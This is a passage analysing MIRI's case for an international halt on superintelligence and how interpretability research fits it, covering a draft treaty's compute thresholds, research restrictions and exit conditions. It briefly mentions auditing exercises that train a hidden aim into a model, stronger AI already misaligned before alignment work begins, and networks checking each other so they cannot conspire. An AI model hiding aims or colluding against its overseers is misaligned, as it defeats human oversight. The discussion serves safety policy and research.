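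The book discusses interpretability in its eleventh chapter, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", which is about how AI companies are approaching the alignment of a superintelligence. According to the online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 11*, the chapter rates how ready the companies are, explains where research "to read and understand AI minds" fits in, and considers whether the companies could simply direct AI to solve the problem for them. The supplement then covers other proposals and reasons for optimism.

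The comparison with alchemy resembles Soares's 2023 complaint that AI used to be a science. Alchemists could produce some results reliably without knowing why their methods worked. Interpretability researchers are trying to find out why AI methods work, so the comparison fits their part of the field least well, even if they have not got very far.

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team briefly assessed how far interpretability had progressed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that researchers can sometimes identify and activate features linked to particular inputs or outputs, but they consider the deeper workings of AI systems effectively opaque. They write that no one can say with any certainty why an AI made a particular choice, or adjust its weights by hand to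 give it a particular goal.

The claim about particular choices is too strong, because Anthropic's rhyming experiment had already traced one such choice to a plan inside the model. The claim about goals is much harder to dispute and matters more to MIRI's argument. Nobody has opened up a language model and given it a lasting goal that would survive a large increase in its abilities.

### What the draft agreement would restrict

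Scher and colleagues wrote their assessment as background to a draft treaty, MIRI's most detailed account of how a halt could work. Soares and Bensinger commented on earlier versions of the paper but don't necessarily endorse it. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits both large training runs and research that could lead to superintelligence, but people could continue to use existing AI systems.

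The limits on training depend on how many arithmetic operations a run takes.

| Training | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval, monitoring and techniques from an approved list |
| New model, above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model from before the agreement, above 10²³ operations | Prohibited |

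Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit allows. Inspectors would also monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper limit.

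Most interpretability experiments fall far below these thresholds. Training a sparse autoencoder with 500 million weights on a billion tokens would take 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is about one three-thousandth of the lower threshold. Training a hidden aim into an existing model for an auditing exercise would count as further training, and would probably stay within the limit on that too.

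The largest models would be less convenient to study. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so even at half a byte per weight it takes up 1,400 gigabytes. The draft requires monitoring for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips. Researchers could still load the whole model onto such chips, but only in a monitored facility.

The restrictions on research are harder to apply, because they depend on what a project is for and what it might lead to. The draft's definitions don't mention interpretability, but they describe the "methods used to create frontier models" as including architectures, training algorithms and ways of selecting data. They leave out methods that don't change a trained model's weights, such as prompting. Probing and steering don't change weights either. However, H3 was a new architecture, and using a model's features to choose its training data is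 a way of selecting data.

On this reading, a team could find a wasteful circuit by permitted means and then break the agreement by designing a better model without it. Finding the circuit might sometimes break the agreement too, because the draft also forbids countries to allow activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). A tool that explained every circuit in a leading model might do that without changing any weights. The exemptions that Scher and colleagues describe are for safe AI with a specific use, such as self-driving cars, so they would do little for someone studying a general language model.

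A new international organization, the Coalition Technical Body, would settle many of these cases. It would keep the list of approved training techniques and could refine the definition of dangerous AI activities. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would sit above it. Each member could veto the technical body's decisions, and the council could adopt its own proposals only by consensus. An interpretability researcher with a new training method would therefore need technical experts to approve it for any run above the lower threshold, and either government could veto that approval.

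This brings back Soares's worry about officials who cannot tell real solutions from false ones. The draft reduces the problem by making the default answer no, but someone still has to decide which research is safe to do during the halt and, eventually, whether the halt can end.

### Why a halt has to cover research

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research, though they say they are not excited about it and that it is normally a bad idea. Their main reason is that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² after a little over four years. Anyone could then train it without approval, on unmonitored chips. If the trend continued, home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues don't want anyone to monitor those.

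They also worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery might come with little warning. A method that replaced deep learning altogether might need much less computation, and the agreement could not withstand it.

The ordering claim also matters during a halt. The earlier concern was that a published insight would help companies in a race. During a halt, the same insight would let a secret project do more with the few chips it could hide, and everyone else could use it once the halt ended.

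The earlier invented example can show how much this might matter. There, publishing everything at a cost of 0.8 years per unit moved dangerous AI from year 9 to year 6.3, too early for alignment in year 8. Now suppose governments stop all other capabilities work for h years, beginning in year 3, while interpretability researchers continue to publish. When the halt ends, companies use everything the researchers have learned. The danger then arrives in the year D for which

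D = 9 + h − 0.8(D − 3),

or D = (11.4 + h) ÷ 1.8. Each year of the halt delays the danger by less than seven months. Even so, a halt of slightly more than three years is enough, because it moves the danger from year 6.3 to just after year 8, when alignment is ready. If researchers kept the dangerous insights to themselves without working more slowly, every year of the halt would bring a full year of delay.

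A halt and closed sharing would therefore work well together, at least in this example. The halt would also remove much of the pressure that makes closed sharing difficult, since employers could not legally use the results to train a stronger model. The coalition would have inspectors and laws instead of the promises that Soares's network had to rely on. But the example makes two unsafe assumptions, that nobody cheats and that eight units are enough.

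### Research that a halt might prevent

One objection to a halt is that it could stop some of the research that would eventually make it safe to continue. Scher and colleagues reply that they want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible. They hope the ban will do negligible damage outside AI but concede that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

The restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty could be broad enough to cover its own past work. MIRI's failed search for a transparent replacement for gradient descent could have produced the kind of alternative to deep learning that Scher and colleagues fear would make the agreement collapse, and they say the restrictions may expand to cover other approaches. Under the treaty, MIRI might have needed to abandon that project or carry it out under supervision. Interpretability researchers would have more freedom, because they can learn a lot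 from models that already exist.

Some critics think existing models are not enough and researchers need a general AI to study. Soares again replies that having one would also make it much easier to destroy the world. Scher and colleagues give a similar answer to people who want a short pause followed by automated alignment research. They say AI systems weak enough to be fairly safe may not be able to solve the problem, while stronger ones may already be misaligned when they start work on it.

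During a halt, interpretability researchers could spend many years studying the models that companies have already released, because nobody has come close to fully explaining a large language model. But Soares expects their tools to fail on systems that have gone through the sharp left turn, and during a halt there would be no such systems to test them on. Researchers could therefore come to understand present models thoroughly and still have to guess about the ones that worry him most.

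Better interpretability could also allow a less strict halt. Scher and colleagues set a low limit on training partly because nobody can reliably predict when an AI will develop a dangerous ability. Nanda and colleagues tracked an ability before it showed in the test scores, but only because they already knew the finished algorithm. Researchers are a long way from spotting dangerous abilities in large models that early, but if they could, a coalition could allow more training and step in when the warning signs appeared.

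### When a halt could end

MIRI wants any ban on superintelligence to be temporary. In its 2024 strategy, it asks for a halt until humanity's understanding has changed drastically and humanity has good reason to be confident in that understanding. It also writes there that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built a superintelligence, and Bourgon told the podcast Clearer Thinking that one people could steer might bring great abundance.

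The draft agreement lists possible conditions for ending the halt. The world might need years of successful work on alignment problems, broad agreement that the field's methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. The halt could last for decades. Interpretability would be important because researchers would need to show that a method had worked inside the system and had not merely improved its answers.

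Soares and Yudkowsky would prefer that people enhance human intelligence instead, perhaps by uploading, which means copying human minds into computers. According to the strategy, one advantage is that regulators would find it easier to recognize success, because they don't have to understand a new theory of cognition to see whether people have become more intelligent.

Several readers of the strategy thought this was unrealistic. One expected enhancement through embryo selection to take decades or generations, which is too slow if general AI is less than ten years away. Another replied that scientists already know enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. A third objected to uploads because whoever owns the computer would have absolute power over the person inside it.

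The most interesting objection for interpretability was that the brain is a mess of interconnections, so an uploaded mind would be a poor candidate for alignment. The reader who raised it would rather build a system from separate networks, have some check the work of others, and make sure they can't conspire. The objection has some force, since people could copy a brain without understanding it. But those who trust an upload do so because it thinks like a human, so they don't need to be able to interpret its inner workings. That trust could be misplaced once the upload becomes much more capable than any human.

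If Soares and Yudkowsky are right that people should not attempt alignment yet, interpretability is less important to the halt than the draft agreement implies. Researchers could still use it to monitor existing systems and warn of danger, but the work of aligning a superintelligence would be left to others later. MIRI has not had to choose between the two routes, because both begin with the same agreement.

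### How sure MIRI is, and whether governments would agree

The whole strategy depends on alignment research being too slow. One reader thought people could solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. By this reader's count, only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it, so a field can look hopeless until someone finds the right concepts. The reader worried that the move toward policy would leave even fewer people looking for them.

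Another reader warned that MIRI could lose its credibility if alignment appeared to make progress over the next few years, whether or not the progress was real. Interpretability is a likely source of such progress. It is easier to tell a politician that an audit found a hidden aim than to explain why the same method might not work on a superintelligence. Someone on MIRI's side replied that people should indeed trust its views less if it turned out to be wrong about alignment, and that they themselves would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that "we won't crack open alignment in time". Interpretability researchers therefore have a clear way to weaken the case for a halt, though the results so far are well short of what MIRI would accept.

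In his 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei objected that AI progress was inexorable and wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He therefore wanted researchers to improve interpretability quickly enough to be ready for very powerful systems. If he was right, campaigning for a halt could use up effort that would do more good in research.

Scher and colleagues admit that neither the American nor the Chinese government was concerned enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They also accept that partial measures would achieve little. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere. But they argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger, because even a 10% chance of human extinction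 far exceeds the risk governments tolerate from nuclear power stations. They propose starting with transparency and other measures that build trust, then adding restrictions as support grows.

This answer explains why a halt would be worthwhile, but not why governments would manage one. In 2022 Soares gave good reasons to doubt that they would, and two of them, the officials' poor judgement and the falling cost of building AI, are still problems that the draft agreement has to work around. MIRI changed its mind mostly because politicians and the public were more willing to listen than it had expected, which is some evidence that they might eventually act.

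MIRI was still campaigning for a halt in October 2026. As far as is publicly known, Soares and Yudkowsky have not withdrawn their praise for interpretability, nor has Soares withdrawn his warning about it.
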